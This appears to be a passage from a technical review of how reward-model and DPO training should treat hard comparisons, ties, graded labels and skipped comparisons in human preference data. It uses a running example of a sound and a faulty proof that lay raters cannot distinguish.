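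In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argued, in reply to Gao and colleagues, that developers should use hard pairs differently instead of discarding them. They defined a hard pair as one whose two responses had similar ratings. DPO results got worse as the training pairs got harder, but the hard pairs helped when the model learned to imitate the higher-rated response instead. This makes sense for close comparisons, since a good response is worth imitating even if the other one is equally good. Imitating the higher-rated response would be risky with the two proofs, where a lay rater may prefer the faulty one.

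| Study | Measure of difficulty | Source of labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Small predicted gap before labelling | A reward model treated as the truth | Hard pairs were the most useful |
| Gao and colleagues | High loss on the recorded label | Mostly language models' ratings | Removing hard pairs helped |
| Qi and colleagues | Small or negative predicted gap for the recorded winner | One human dataset and three synthetic ones | The hardest 10% did nearly as well as all the data, except on reasoning |
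| Pang and colleagues | Similar ratings for the two responses | Language models' ratings | Hard pairs hurt DPO but were useful to imitate |

Part of the harm in these studies may be specific to DPO. Pang and colleagues attribute it to a side effect of training on two similar responses: the language model becomes less likely to write either one. A separate reward model does not have this problem, because lowering both scores by the same amount does not change how they compare. None of the four studies used skips to decide which pairs were hard.

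### Comparisons that divide raters

A comparison can also be hard because raters want different things. Zhang and colleagues found such disagreement in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The causes included vague prompts, preferences about length, formatting (20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2), taste in creative writing (14% and 22%), and how much technical knowledge an answer assumed (10% in each). Factual errors and other faults contributed to only 14% and 24%. A disagreement can have several causes, so these shares overlap.

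A reward model should predict a smaller reward gap between two responses when annotators are divided than when they are unanimous. Zhang and colleagues trained separate Bradley-Terry models on the majority's choices and on every annotator's choice. Both kinds of model predicted similar gaps for divided pairs and for pairs where annotators agreed. Even on MultiPref pairs that most annotators had declared a tie, the model trained on majority choices gave the response it scored higher an average 66% probability of being preferred, compared with 79% on pairs with a clear, undisputed winner. The higher-scored response always gets at least 50%, so small random errors explain some of the excess over 50%.

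They had more success with reward models that predict a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. These models were better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The result is about disagreement rather than abstention, but it suggests that an ordinary reward model's scores wouldn't show when people can't judge the responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes a related test of whether reward models avoid strong preferences between equally correct answers. Avoiding them is right for close comparisons, but not for comparisons that annotators lack the expertise to judge, such as the two proofs.

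### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained a reward model without the comparisons that real raters skipped and then tested it against expert labels. The experiment would need a large set of comparisons that experts had labelled in full and that lay raters had been free to skip. Researchers could train one reward model on the expert labels with the skipped comparisons removed, and another with the same number of comparisons removed at random. Any difference would come from which comparisons were missing, because the amount of data and the quality of the labels would be the same. They could also train a third model that includes the lay raters' forced choices on the skipped comparisons, to test whether guesses are better than no labels.

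The test set would have to include comparisons that the lay raters skipped, with results on those comparisons reported separately. A test set built only from the same raters' answers would also lack them, so the damage could go unnoticed.

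## How much does a tie option recover?

A rater who sees no difference between two responses but must name a winner adds an arbitrary label to the data. A tie button removes the need to guess. Training can then use the tie as a 50/50 label in the ordinary loss, as a third outcome in a statistical model, or as the midpoint of a graded scale. All three methods treat a tie as a sign of equal quality, which suits close comparisons such as the two jogging tips. If raters also press the button when they lack the expertise to judge, as with the two proofs, these methods can erase most of a large reward gap between the responses.

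### Ties as 50/50 labels

The simplest method, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, records a tie as half a win for each response and keeps the Bradley-Terry loss. A tie then pulls the two scores together with a strength equal to the model's current predicted probability that the higher-scoring response wins, minus one half. This strength is 0 when the scores are equal, 0.23 when they differ by 1, and 0.45 when they differ by 3.

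Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Selective Tie Learning* to choose which ties to train on. They made ties by editing a preferred response in ways meant to leave its quality unchanged, then picked the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. This achieved a comparable effect with fewer ties than random selection. The same rule would be risky with ties from human raters, because a large predicted gap may also mean that the rater missed a real difference.

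On average, labeling a tie 50/50 has the same effect as having the rater flip a coin. If ties follow Rao and Kupper's model with t = 2, either method shrinks a true gap of 1 to 0.90, which is the figure Liu and colleagues' formula gives for random guessing.

If undecided raters would otherwise flip a coin, the tie button leaves the bias unchanged but makes the estimate more precise, because counting a tie as half a win avoids the random error of a coin flip. A hundred judgements with ties estimate the gap about as precisely as 148 forced choices with coin flips. If the undecided raters would instead have followed their slight leanings, labelling their ties 50/50 discards those leanings. The loss is larger if ties follow Davidson's model with v at 1, because undecided raters then lean towards A as often as everyone else does, and the 50/50 label reduces the gap to 0.66.

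When real annotators guess, they may also share a bias, for example towards the longer or more confident response. A tie option prevents that bias as well as the random error.

### Ties as a third outcome

Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's both give a tie its own probability, which is highest when the two responses have equal scores. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's answer. Training on wins widens the gap between the scores and training on ties narrows it, so the gap converges to the size at which these effects balance.

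Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, show that the Rao-Kupper model is the Bradley-Terry formula with a handicap. A's score must exceed B's by log t for A to have an even chance of winning outright. Rao and Kupper interpreted the handicap as a limit on how small a difference judges can perceive.

If the tie model is right, fitting it recovers the true gap. The table gives the gap each treatment would yield for one pair with a true gap of 1, given unlimited votes and with t or v fitted to those votes.

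| Treatment of ties | Ties follow Rao-Kupper (t = 2) | Ties follow Davidson (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Use 50/50 labels | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Fit the Rao-Kupper model | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Fit Davidson's model | 1.31 | 1.00 |

Fitting the wrong tie model can produce a larger error than using 50/50 labels. When Rao and Kupper's model is true, fitting Davidson's misestimates the gap by 0.31, while 50/50 labels misestimate it by 0.10. For a single pair, Davidson's model gives the same estimate as deleting the ties, because v can adjust to fit any number of them. Ties affect its estimate only if the developer fixes v or several pairs share it.

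### Experiments with tie-aware training

The main published tests use DPO, and most of their ties came from automatic scores or AI judges.

Chen and colleagues tested translation and summarisation. For each Chinese sentence, they sampled 32 English translations and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They treated the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tie. For summaries, they first trained a model on all the pairs, then, for each prompt, counted the pair with the smallest implied reward gap as a tie.

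Plain DPO did worse when its training data included these ties as ordinary wins for the higher-scoring response than when it trained on clear pairs alone. With a Rao-Kupper or Davidson loss, adding the ties left performance about the same as with clear pairs alone, but the model drifted less from its starting point. The ties did little to improve the translations or summaries, and mainly limited unnecessary changes to the model.

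Training with ties also improved the gaps that the models implied for new translations. A DPO model trained only on clear pairs strongly favoured one response in most ties. Its gaps on ties averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2. Adding ties and using the Rao-Kupper loss cut the standard deviation to 1.3. The share of ties classified correctly rose from 33% to 72%, while the share of clear pairs classified correctly fell from 87% to 75%. The improvement on ties matters because Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models barely reduce their gaps even where most annotators saw a tie.

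In slides on the 2025 version of the study, Chen reports performance gains from two other kinds of tie. In translation, a tie was a pair that different quality measures ranked in opposite orders. In school mathematics, it was a random pair of solutions from problems where all eight samples reached the right answer. The mathematics ties are the most reliable in any of these experiments because an answer key established them, but raters are also much less needed where an answer key exists.

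Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, used a Rao-Kupper loss on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored every response. They counted two responses with the same score as a tie, and 17% of the dataset's pairs were ties. They built training sets of 20,000 pairs with different shares of ties and trained two language models on each. The table shows the models' average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Ties in training data | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, TODO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, TODO |
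|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 73.6% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 73.7% | 74.5% | 76.8% |
| 20% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| 30% | 69.2% | 72.5% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

TODO beats DPO in every row, including the first, where the training data has no ties. The only difference between the methods in that row is the handicap, which makes training push for a larger gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Adding ties changed TODO's own accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.8 percentage points, so ties explain little of its advantage. TODO was ahead of DPO in only four of the eight comparisons on the test's "Chat Hard" section.

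Guo and colleagues also ran one experiment with human ties, using 20,000 votes from Arena, of which 17% were ties. On 1,500 test pairs, TODO was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 76.3% for DPO trained with the ties and 77.5% for DPO trained without them. TODO's lead over DPO without ties is 15 test pairs, about the size of the sampling error. The lead also depends on the handicap. At the value used in their main experiments, adding human ties raised TODO's accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.9%, and at a larger value, adding them lowered its accuracy from 77.3% to 76.4%. Human ties probably shouldn't enter training as wins, but this experiment can't establish whether training on them as ties is better than deleting them.

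Liu and colleagues had no ties labeled by people, which they call the main limitation of their study. They used two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to judge whether the responses in each pair of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data were equally good. Llama labeled 847 of the more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen labeled 3,553. They then trained models on mixtures of ties and clear pairs. A model trained with the Rao-Kupper loss beat one trained with plain DPO more often as the share of ties grew, and it won clearly when all the pairs were ties.

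That last result is weaker evidence for ties than it appears. In DPO, the implied reward gap between two responses starts at zero, and a tie doesn't move a gap that is already zero. A model trained only on ties should therefore not change. If it beat plain DPO, that is probably because plain DPO got worse by learning arbitrary winners.

Liu and colleagues also tried to correct forced-choice data by assuming that raters flip a coin when two responses seem equally good to them. The correction uses their formula to infer the gap that would have produced each learned gap. With t set to 5, it raised a very small model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 53% to 60%. A larger model trained this way won 56% of decided comparisons against one trained with ordinary DPO when Llama was the judge, and 54% when Qwen was. Developers may therefore recover part of the benefit without a tie button, if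 raters' guesses were random.

*PLC-DPO* (2026) infers during training which recorded wins are really ties. In one test, its developers replaced 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs that had equal scores. The method scored 68.5 against DPO trained on the same data, while a rival method, RE-PO, scored 51.6. The inserted pairs were all ties, so the test doesn't cover wins where the annotator was guessing about a real difference.

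The assumed rate of ties varies widely across these studies. When two responses are exactly equal, the settings imply a tie 50% of the time for Chen and colleagues, 24% in Guo and colleagues' main experiments, and 67% for Liu and colleagues. Chen and colleagues assumed their figure, and the other two groups tried several values and kept one that trained well, so no group estimated how often raters actually tie.

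Some evidence suggests that people's ties tend to mark close comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes between pairs of AI models and found a median tie share of 21.1% where the decisive votes split almost evenly. Across all well-sampled pairs, the share of ties correlated at −0.575 with the winning margin. By contrast, Tang and colleagues found that the closeness of two models' ratings hardly affected the chance of a draw. Averaging over many prompts may make a weak tendency in single votes look stronger. Even if the tendency is strong, many individual ties could still come from people who couldn't judge.

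### What a tie teaches about features

A tie between two different responses is also evidence about whether their differences matter. If a short and a long answer are equally good, length didn't matter in that comparison, and training on the tie reduces the weight the model puts on length.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) build a training method on this idea in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They prove, for a simplified model, that preference training gives weight to irrelevant features that correlate with quality, even if every label is right and the data are unlimited. To counter this, they add pairs of equal value, labeled at random or in both directions, which works without changing the loss.

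In their main test, a small Llama model chose between two hotels. Price, star rating, amenities and distance from a convention centre determined which was better, but in the training data so did irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size, with a correlation of 0.99. The researchers then reversed that correlation. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the research, gives the results:

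| Training data | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 92% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92% | 87% |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most persuasive because both models trained on the same amount of data, and the kind of tie made a 10-point difference. But the researchers built the ties from known hotel values, so no rater could have mistaken a good hotel for a bad one.

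The post advises companies to let annotators mark two responses as about equally good. It adds that some companies seem to collect these ties already but leave them out of training. Chen and colleagues likewise note that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses before DPO. On this view, the discarded pairs were the comparisons best suited to teaching a model what not to reward.

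In comments on the post, a reader asked what would happen if the judge could tell only whether a response looks good, not whether it is good. The reply conceded that tie training can't take a model beyond the best judgement available. Tie training can still reduce the weight a model gives to cues that impress a hasty judge, if a more careful judge declares the ties.

For expertise-limited comparisons, the danger is greater than that exchange implies. The sound and faulty proofs look alike to a lay rater, so a tie from that rater trains the model to put less weight on the features that separate sound arguments from faulty ones. Just as the hotel model learned to ignore street numbers, a reward model would learn to ignore soundness, and the error would carry over to other proofs.

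### When a tie means "can't tell"

The cost is easy to calculate. Suppose a pair has a true gap of 1, but 60% of raters can't judge it and press the tie button. The other 40% answer and are representative of everyone, so 73% of them choose A. With 50/50 labels, A's share of all the votes is

0.40 × 0.731 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 59.2%,

which gives a learned gap of 0.37. Deleting the 60% would keep the gap at 1. For the two proofs, where the true gap is 3, the same calculation gives 0.76.

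A tie model doesn't solve the problem. Fitting Rao and Kupper's model to these votes gives a gap of 0.62, which would be correct if the 60% of raters who chose neutral had compared the responses and found them about equal. Davidson's model gives 1 if v is fitted to this pair alone, but 0.56 if the developer has fixed v at 1. The votes are the same whether the neutral raters meant "equal" or "can't tell", so no loss can be right in both cases.

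Mistaken ties do the most damage where the real difference is large. If a reward model has correctly learned a gap of 3 between the proofs, one more correct expert label under the ordinary loss widens the gap with a strength of 0.05, while a 50/50 tie narrows it with a strength of 0.45, more than nine times as much. With Chen and colleagues' settings, a tie's effect is between six and seven times as strong as a correct label's under the Rao-Kupper loss, and less than twice as strong under Davidson's. Davidson's loss is therefore safer if a developer suspects that some ties are really abstentions.

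A developer could also let the width of the undecided zone differ between raters, which fits Rao and Kupper's idea of a limit of perception. If t is 3 for a mathematician, a tie is 4.4 times as likely at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 3, so it is fairly strong evidence that two proofs are equal. If t is 50 for a lay rater, a tie is only 1.3 times as likely, so it is weak evidence. But the developer would need to know who gave each tie and how wide that person's zone is for proofs, since the same person's zone may be much narrower for jogging tips.

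*When Labelers Stay Silent* (ICML 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that respecting a labeller's limits matters more than using a more capable labeller. Its method lets a labeller "stay silent" when the difference between two responses is too small for that labeller to detect, then trains on the silence as a tie. The paper reports that small AI models labelling this way produced better-aligned systems than large models or human experts that had to pick one of the two responses.

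The finding is plausible for ordinary chat data, where many pairs are close and a forced choice mostly adds noise. But the comparison changes both the labeller and the permitted answers, so it doesn't show that small models would beat experts who could also declare ties. The definition of silence also covers both a small model that can't distinguish the jogging tips, where a tie is about right, and one that can't distinguish the proofs, where a tie misses a large difference. If benchmarks contain few pairs like the proofs, treating silence as a tie will look better on them than it would on research-level work.

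### Both good or both bad

*When Labelers Stay Silent* also sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad". The Bradley-Terry loss can't use this distinction, because it depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, and a tie gets the same 50/50 label whether both answers are excellent or terrible.

Tie models have the same limitation. Guo and colleagues suggest that their loss lets a language model learn from the content and format of both tied responses, but their formula makes this doubtful. Under that formula, a tie that makes one response more likely makes the other less likely, and a tie has no effect when the implied gap is already zero.

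Using the distinction between "both good" and "both bad" ties requires an additional objective that applies to each response separately. A developer could train the language model to imitate both responses in a "both good" pair and to avoid both in a "both bad" one. Similarly, a developer could train a reward model to score good responses above a fixed threshold and bad ones below it. Pang and colleagues' finding that hard pairs are useful to imitate suggests that "both good" ties could be valuable, since imitation doesn't require either response to be better.

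The split also recovers some information about why a rater declared a tie, since someone who marks two answers "both bad" has formed a view of each. The benefit disappears if the same button also covers uncertainty, as in the audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, where "Both bad / cannot judge" was a single option. On the proofs, a lay rater impressed by both would press "both good". Treating that as a 50/50 label would shrink the gap between their scores, but training the language model to imitate both would go further and teach it to write the faulty proof.

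### Graded answers and response times

A graded scale lets annotators choose among several degrees of preference instead of just a win or a tie. Training can convert each degree into a soft label, which is the share of a win credited to A. A clear win for A gets 1, a tie gets 0.5, and a slight preference for A gets a value in between. The loss is the one Christiano and colleagues used for ties, weighted by these shares. For any one pair, the best-fitting probability is the average of the labels, so the right value for "A is slightly better" is the share of such cases in which A would win a forced choice.

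Suppose that share is 60% and every rater calls A slightly better. Recording these answers as full wins would keep widening the reward gap between A and B for as long as training continued. Recording them as 0.6 gives a gap of 0.41 and avoids the random variation in forced choices between similar responses. However, the 60% is hard to determine and could differ between raters and between labelling companies. In HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, raters from one company gave much stronger judgements than raters from another.

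Strength ratings can also set a margin, so that a response rated far better must lead by more than one rated slightly better. Guo and colleagues tested one such method, DPO with an offset, on UltraFeedback without ties. It was right on 76.8% of 1,500 test pairs, compared with 76.4% for ordinary DPO, a difference of about six pairs. The margins came from GPT-4's scores, so the result is weak evidence about strength ratings from people, but it gives no reason to expect a large improvement.

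"Slightly better" is ambiguous in the same way as a tie, but less so. It may mean a small difference that the rater sees clearly or a large one that the rater only suspects. A lay reader with a faint suspicion about the faulty proof might call the sound one slightly better, and a soft label of 0.6 would shrink a gap of 3 to 0.41. The label still does less harm than a tie because it preserves the direction of the preference.

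Response times can be used to estimate preference strength without asking raters another question. People tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the two are close. Raw times are a poor measure because they also depend on the length of the responses, the rater's reading speed and interruptions. A more careful method ranks times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those judged by the same rater, instead of using the number of seconds. Agreement between raters can also indicate preference strength.

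Such adjustments can remove the effect of a slow reader, but they can't make time a reliable measure of how strong a preference is on expert work. A mathematician may need twenty minutes to find the flaw in one proof and then be certain that the other is better. Someone who judges by fluency could choose the faulty proof in thirty seconds. A model that treats fast choices as strong preferences would count the mathematician's judgement as weak and the mistaken one as strong.

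## How much can be recovered by modelling when raters abstain?

Tie buttons and graded scales help only when a rater gives a judgement. If a rater abstains and the developer recorded the abstention, the developer can still try to estimate what the rater would have answered. Every such estimate depends on an assumption about why raters abstain.

### What the counts leave open

Suppose 100 raters see a pair, and 42 choose A, 18 choose B and 40 abstain. A's share of the whole group would be 42% if all 40 abstainers would have chosen B, and 82% if they would all have chosen A. The table shows two possibilities inside that range.

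| | Abstainers split like everyone else | Abstainers mostly prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers recorded (A, B) | 42, 18 | 42, 18 |
| Hidden preferences of abstainers (A, B) | 28, 12 | 4, 36 |
| Everyone (A, B) | 70, 30 | 46, 54 |
| Response probability of A's supporters | 60% | 91% |
| Response probability of B's supporters | 60% | 33% |
| True reward gap | 0.85 | −0.16 |

The developer has the same data in both cases, but the majority prefers A in one and B in the other.

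Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) prove in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* that such a range is sharp, meaning that no method can rule out any value in it from the counts alone. They trace the result to the econometrician Charles Manski. For a choice between two responses, the width of the range equals the share of raters who abstain. If 40% abstain, the range is 40 percentage points wide, even with 100,000 raters. When 70% of those who answer prefer response A, A is certain to have a majority among all raters only if fewer than about 29% abstain. Most real pairs go to a single rater, and if that rater abstains, the range runs from 0% to 100%, so in practice a developer would have to pool similar comparisons.

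A developer can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much the two sides differ in how often they answer. If neither side answers more than twice as often as the other, A's share lies between 54% and 82%. Most raters could prefer B only if A's supporters answered more than 2.3 times as often as B's. Whether that is plausible depends on the task and can't be determined from the counts.

These ranges assume that everyone who abstained had a preference. Some may have had none, as with the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting. If none of the 40 abstainers had a preference, there is nothing to recover, and A's share among people with a preference is 70%. If some did, that share still lies between 42% and 82%.

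### Weighting the answers that exist

Inverse-probability weighting makes each answered comparison stand in for similar ones that raters skipped. The developer first fits a model that predicts the probability that a rater will answer, based on the prompt, the responses and anything recorded about the rater. The developer then weights each label by 1 divided by that probability. If raters answer 90% of 1,000 casual comparisons and 20% of 1,000 technical ones, each casual label counts about 1.1 times and each technical label 5 times, which restores the original balance between casual and technical comparisons.

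This correction is unnecessary for a correctly specified reward model when skipping depends only on the prompt and responses, but it can help a misspecified one. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, where skipping moved the best response to last place, counting each remaining label on that response's comparisons five times would return it to first place.

Weighting makes the estimates less precise. In the casual and technical example, the 1,100 weighted labels are worth about 650 equally weighted ones. If raters answered only 1% of the technical comparisons, the ten resulting labels would each count 100 times, including any that came from a careless click. Capping the weights limits the damage from such clicks but brings back part of the original imbalance. Weighting can't correct for a type of comparison that nobody answers.

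Frauen and colleagues reduce the dependence on large weights by combining them with predictions. Their estimator starts with a predicted preference for every comparison, which can draw on an AI judge. Where a label exists, it adds the difference between the label and the prediction, divided by the response probability. When predictions are accurate, these differences are small, so large weights have less effect. In simulations with 1,000 observations, the error in models' average win rates was 0.15, compared with 0.38 using predictions alone. The 95% intervals contained the true value 94% of the time, compared with 17% using predictions alone.

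The method ranks language models, so its labelling probability describes which pairs of models have a vote on a given prompt, not whether a rater saw two responses and declined to judge them. Frauen and colleagues tested it on real votes from Chatbot Arena, which don't include abstentions. They warn that their correction can't remove bias if votes are missing not at random, and suggest that future work compute ranges instead.

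The example of 100 raters shows why weighting fails in that situation. The overall response probability is 60%, so every label gets a weight of 1.67 and A's share stays at 70%, even if the abstainers mostly prefer B. The correct weights in that case would be 1.1 for each A and 3 for each B. Calculating them requires knowing how likely each side's supporters are to respond, which depends on the missing answers.

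On expertise-limited comparisons, weighting can make the labels worse even when its assumptions hold. On the reassigned proofs, where lay raters answered only 20% of the time, weighting by the inverse of each group's response probability would count each lay label five times. The share of labels favouring the sound proof would then fall to 36.5%, the share expected if everyone had to answer. All the methods in this section that reconstruct missing answers have this limitation, because the answer a lay rater would have given may be wrong.

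### Modelling answering and choosing together

The economist James Heckman proposed a way to handle answers that are missing not at random in the 1970s. A Heckman-type selection model has two equations, which for preference data could be

the rater answers if a + z + u > 0,

the rater prefers A if g + e > 0.

Here a is the general willingness to answer, g is the strength of the preference for A, and z is a variable that affects willingness. The random terms u and e vary by rater and may be correlated. A positive correlation means that people who lean towards A are also more likely to answer. The developer estimates all the parameters together by finding the values that best fit the votes for A, the votes for B and the abstentions.

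The method can't work without z because the model has three unknowns (the willingness, the preference and the correlation), while the counts of 42, 18 and 40 provide only two independent facts, since they must add up to 100. The variable z must affect whether people answer but have no other connection with what they prefer, a requirement statisticians call an exclusion condition.

One possible approach is to assign comparisons at random to raters who differ in how willing they are to choose an answer rather than abstain. For example, a developer could randomly divide 200 similar comparisons between willing and reluctant raters, with 100 going to each group.

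| Raters | Choose A | Choose B | Abstain | Possible share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 54 | 32 | 14 | 54–68% |
| Reluctant | 30 | 4 | 66 | 30–96% |

If the two groups would have the same preferences, A's true share must lie in both ranges, so it is between 54% and 68%. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, prove that this is the best possible range without further assumptions. They also give a formula for an exact answer. With two groups, it divides the difference in votes for A by the difference in response rates:

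(54 − 30) / (86 − 34) = 46%.

The willing raters gave 52 more answers than the reluctant ones, and 24 of these (46%) were for A. The formula requires these extra answers to be representative of everyone's, which they can't be here because 46% lies outside the range. Chen, Li and Mao call the condition behind the formula very strong and often implausible.

The same counts lead to quite different conclusions under different methods:

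| Method | Assumption | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Delete abstentions | Abstainers split like the people who answer | 70% |
| Weight by each group's response probability | The same, within each group | 76% |
| Combine the two ranges | Both groups would have the same preferences | 54–68% |
| Exact formula | The same, and the extra answers are representative | 46% |
| Heckman's model | Same preferences, and random terms that follow a joint bell curve | About 55% |

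Weighting does worse than deletion here because it counts reluctant raters more, and their few answers are the most lopsided. Heckman's model gives an estimate within the range, but its precision comes from assuming a normal distribution.

A developer can also train on the ranges directly. Chen, Li and Mao choose the classifier with the smallest worst-case error over all the values that the data allow. With two classes, each item counts towards the class that its range comes closer to, and an item with a range from 0% to 100% has no influence. They tested this method on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, where ten simulated bank officers decided which outcomes to hide. The method did better than the exact formula, even when the formula's condition held, probably because the formula's ratio is hard to estimate. Inverse-probability weighting did about as well as ignoring the missing labels.

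### When a different rater means a different preference

Sending a comparison to a different rater can change the answer as well as the chance of getting one, because preferences depend on the rater. This differs from lending, where whether a borrower repays doesn't depend on which officer would have approved the loan. Raters who are willing to answer may be experts or merely overconfident, and either way their preferences could differ from those of reluctant raters.

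The data can sometimes show that the exclusion condition fails. On the reassigned proofs, the mathematicians' answers put the share preferring the sound proof at exactly 95%. Of 100 lay raters, 6 choose the sound proof, 14 choose the faulty one and 80 abstain, so their share could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. Since 95% is outside that range, the two groups can't have the same preferences. But the ranges can overlap even when the groups' preferences differ, so overlap doesn't establish the exclusion condition.

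A better z would change how willing raters are to pick a response without changing how they judge the responses. For example, a platform could randomly assign some raters an instruction to avoid "can't tell" and others a neutral instruction. This wouldn't work if the instruction also changed how carefully raters read.

### Evidence from refused HIV tests

Health surveys provide the clearest evidence of how selection models perform on real refusals. People who have or suspect HIV may decline a test more often, so the results can be missing not at random. In *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates*, McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues (2015) use the interviewer's identity as z. A persuasive interviewer gets more people to agree to a test but doesn't affect whether they have HIV.

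Palma, Marra and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, applied this idea to surveys of 142,706 people in seven African countries. Overall, 84.1% took the test, and consent rates varied between interviewers from 60% to 100%. The estimates for men in Tanzania differed widely:

| Method | Estimated share with HIV |
|---|---|
| Men who took the test, no further correction | 3.3% |
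| Inverse-probability weighting | 3.8% |
| Filling in missing results from recorded characteristics | 5.4% |
| Selection model | 7.9% |
| Range if every refuser is negative or every refuser is positive | 2.7–20.1% |

The selection model more than doubles the uncorrected figure and implies that about a third of the untested men had HIV. That may be right, but it depends on the assumed relationship between refusing and being infected. Palma and colleagues tried 19 mathematical forms for this relationship. One group gave estimates of about 4–5% and another gave 6–8%. The second group fitted the data better, which favours the higher figure. However, when they restricted the analysis to people who had completed an interview, the estimated bias was inconsistent with the main results in size and direction.

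They stress that the exclusion condition cannot be tested. The surveys matched interviewers to areas by language, and supervisors may have sent the best interviewers to the most difficult places. If those places also had more HIV, the interviewer's identity would be related to infection, which would violate the condition. They recommend that future surveys assign interviewers at random. Preference projects could randomise more easily because software already distributes the comparisons, but differences in raters' preferences would still be a problem.

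### Using an AI judge's verdict on skipped comparisons

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong use a different kind of extra variable, which they call a weak shadow variable. It must be related to the missing answer, but once that answer is known, it must have no further connection with whether the person answers. An AI judge's verdict could play this role in preference data, because the judge can compare two responses even when the rater didn't.

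Suppose the earlier counts of 42, 18 and 40 come from 100 similar comparisons, each seen by one rater. Where raters answered, the judge favoured A on 80% of the comparisons on which they chose A, and on 30% of those on which they chose B. On the 40 skipped comparisons, the judge favours A half the time. If x is the share of these on which the rater would have chosen A, then

0.8x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.5,

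so x is 40%, and A's share of all 100 comparisons is 58%. The judge doesn't have to be accurate, only to make the same kinds of error at the same rates on skipped comparisons as on answered ones.

That assumption is doubtful for hard comparisons, since whatever makes a rater skip may also confuse the judge. If the judge's rates on the skipped comparisons were 65% and 45%, x would be 25% and A's overall share would be 52%. The developer couldn't detect this difference, because measuring those rates requires the missing answers.

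In experiments based on real customer-service conversations, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong used language models to judge each conversation and estimate missing satisfaction ratings. The models' judgements made the ranges about 89% narrower. Once the actual rating was known, the judgements added little or nothing to predictions of who would leave a rating, which supports the assumption in that setting. However, customers may leave no rating because they are busy or only mildly satisfied, and neither reason makes a conversation harder for a language model to judge.

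### Inferring preferences from copied responses

ImplicitRM, the method in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, divides users into four groups by whether they like a response and whether they are inclined to act on it. A user who copies a response is in the group that likes it and is inclined to act, but a user who doesn't copy it could be in any of the other three.

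Suppose the current models give a user a 60% chance of liking a response and a 50% chance of copying a response they like. The chance that the user copies the response is then 30%. If the user doesn't copy it, the chance that they liked it is 0.30/0.70, or 43%. Training counts the uncopied response as 43% liked and 57% disliked, updates both models, and repeats the calculation.

The paper proves that this training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct, but they are hard to estimate correctly. A copy rate of 30% fits a response that 60% of users like and half of those users copy, and it also fits a response that 30% like and all of those users copy. The derivation assumes that liking and acting are independent given the text, but even then we can observe only the product of their probabilities. The form of the two models is used to separate these probabilities,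 and there is no equivalent of a randomly assigned interviewer.

In tests, ImplicitRM recovered hidden ratings better than competing methods. On the HelpSteer dataset, it explained 31% of the variation in whether responses were rated helpful, compared with 12% when training treated every uncopied response as disliked. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 52% and 15%. However, the tests simulated copying by hiding some of the positive ratings in existing datasets.

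ImplicitRM's task also differs from handling skipped comparisons. It scores single responses and has to infer whether a lack of feedback means dislike, whereas a skip button records that the rater gave no judgement. The skip still doesn't show which response the rater would have preferred. ImplicitRM assumes that liking a response and acting on it are independent, which rules out the most harmful skips, those that depend on the rater's preference.

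### When an abstention is itself evidence

The approaches so far try to reconstruct missing answers. An abstention can also be evidence about the responses, if raters tend to abstain when the right answer is uncertain. Whether it counts as evidence depends on how the model links a rater's decision to answer with their choice between the responses.

*Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2019) models labels and abstentions separately. It studies active learning, which means choosing which items to send for labelling, in a setting where each abstention uses up part of the budget. The method maintains one set of beliefs about the labels and another about how likely the labeller is to abstain. A returned label updates both, but an abstention updates only the second. The model assumes that labels and abstentions are independent, so an abstention provides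 no information about the missing label.

Nguyen and colleagues' method selects items partly to learn when the labeller abstains. When two labels seem equally likely, its main selection rule gives the highest score to an item with a one-in-three chance of abstention, above one the labeller is sure to answer. This makes sense if the developer will use the same labeller again and wants to know which topics to avoid. The method also assumes that every returned label is true, which is unlikely to hold for lay raters who guess.

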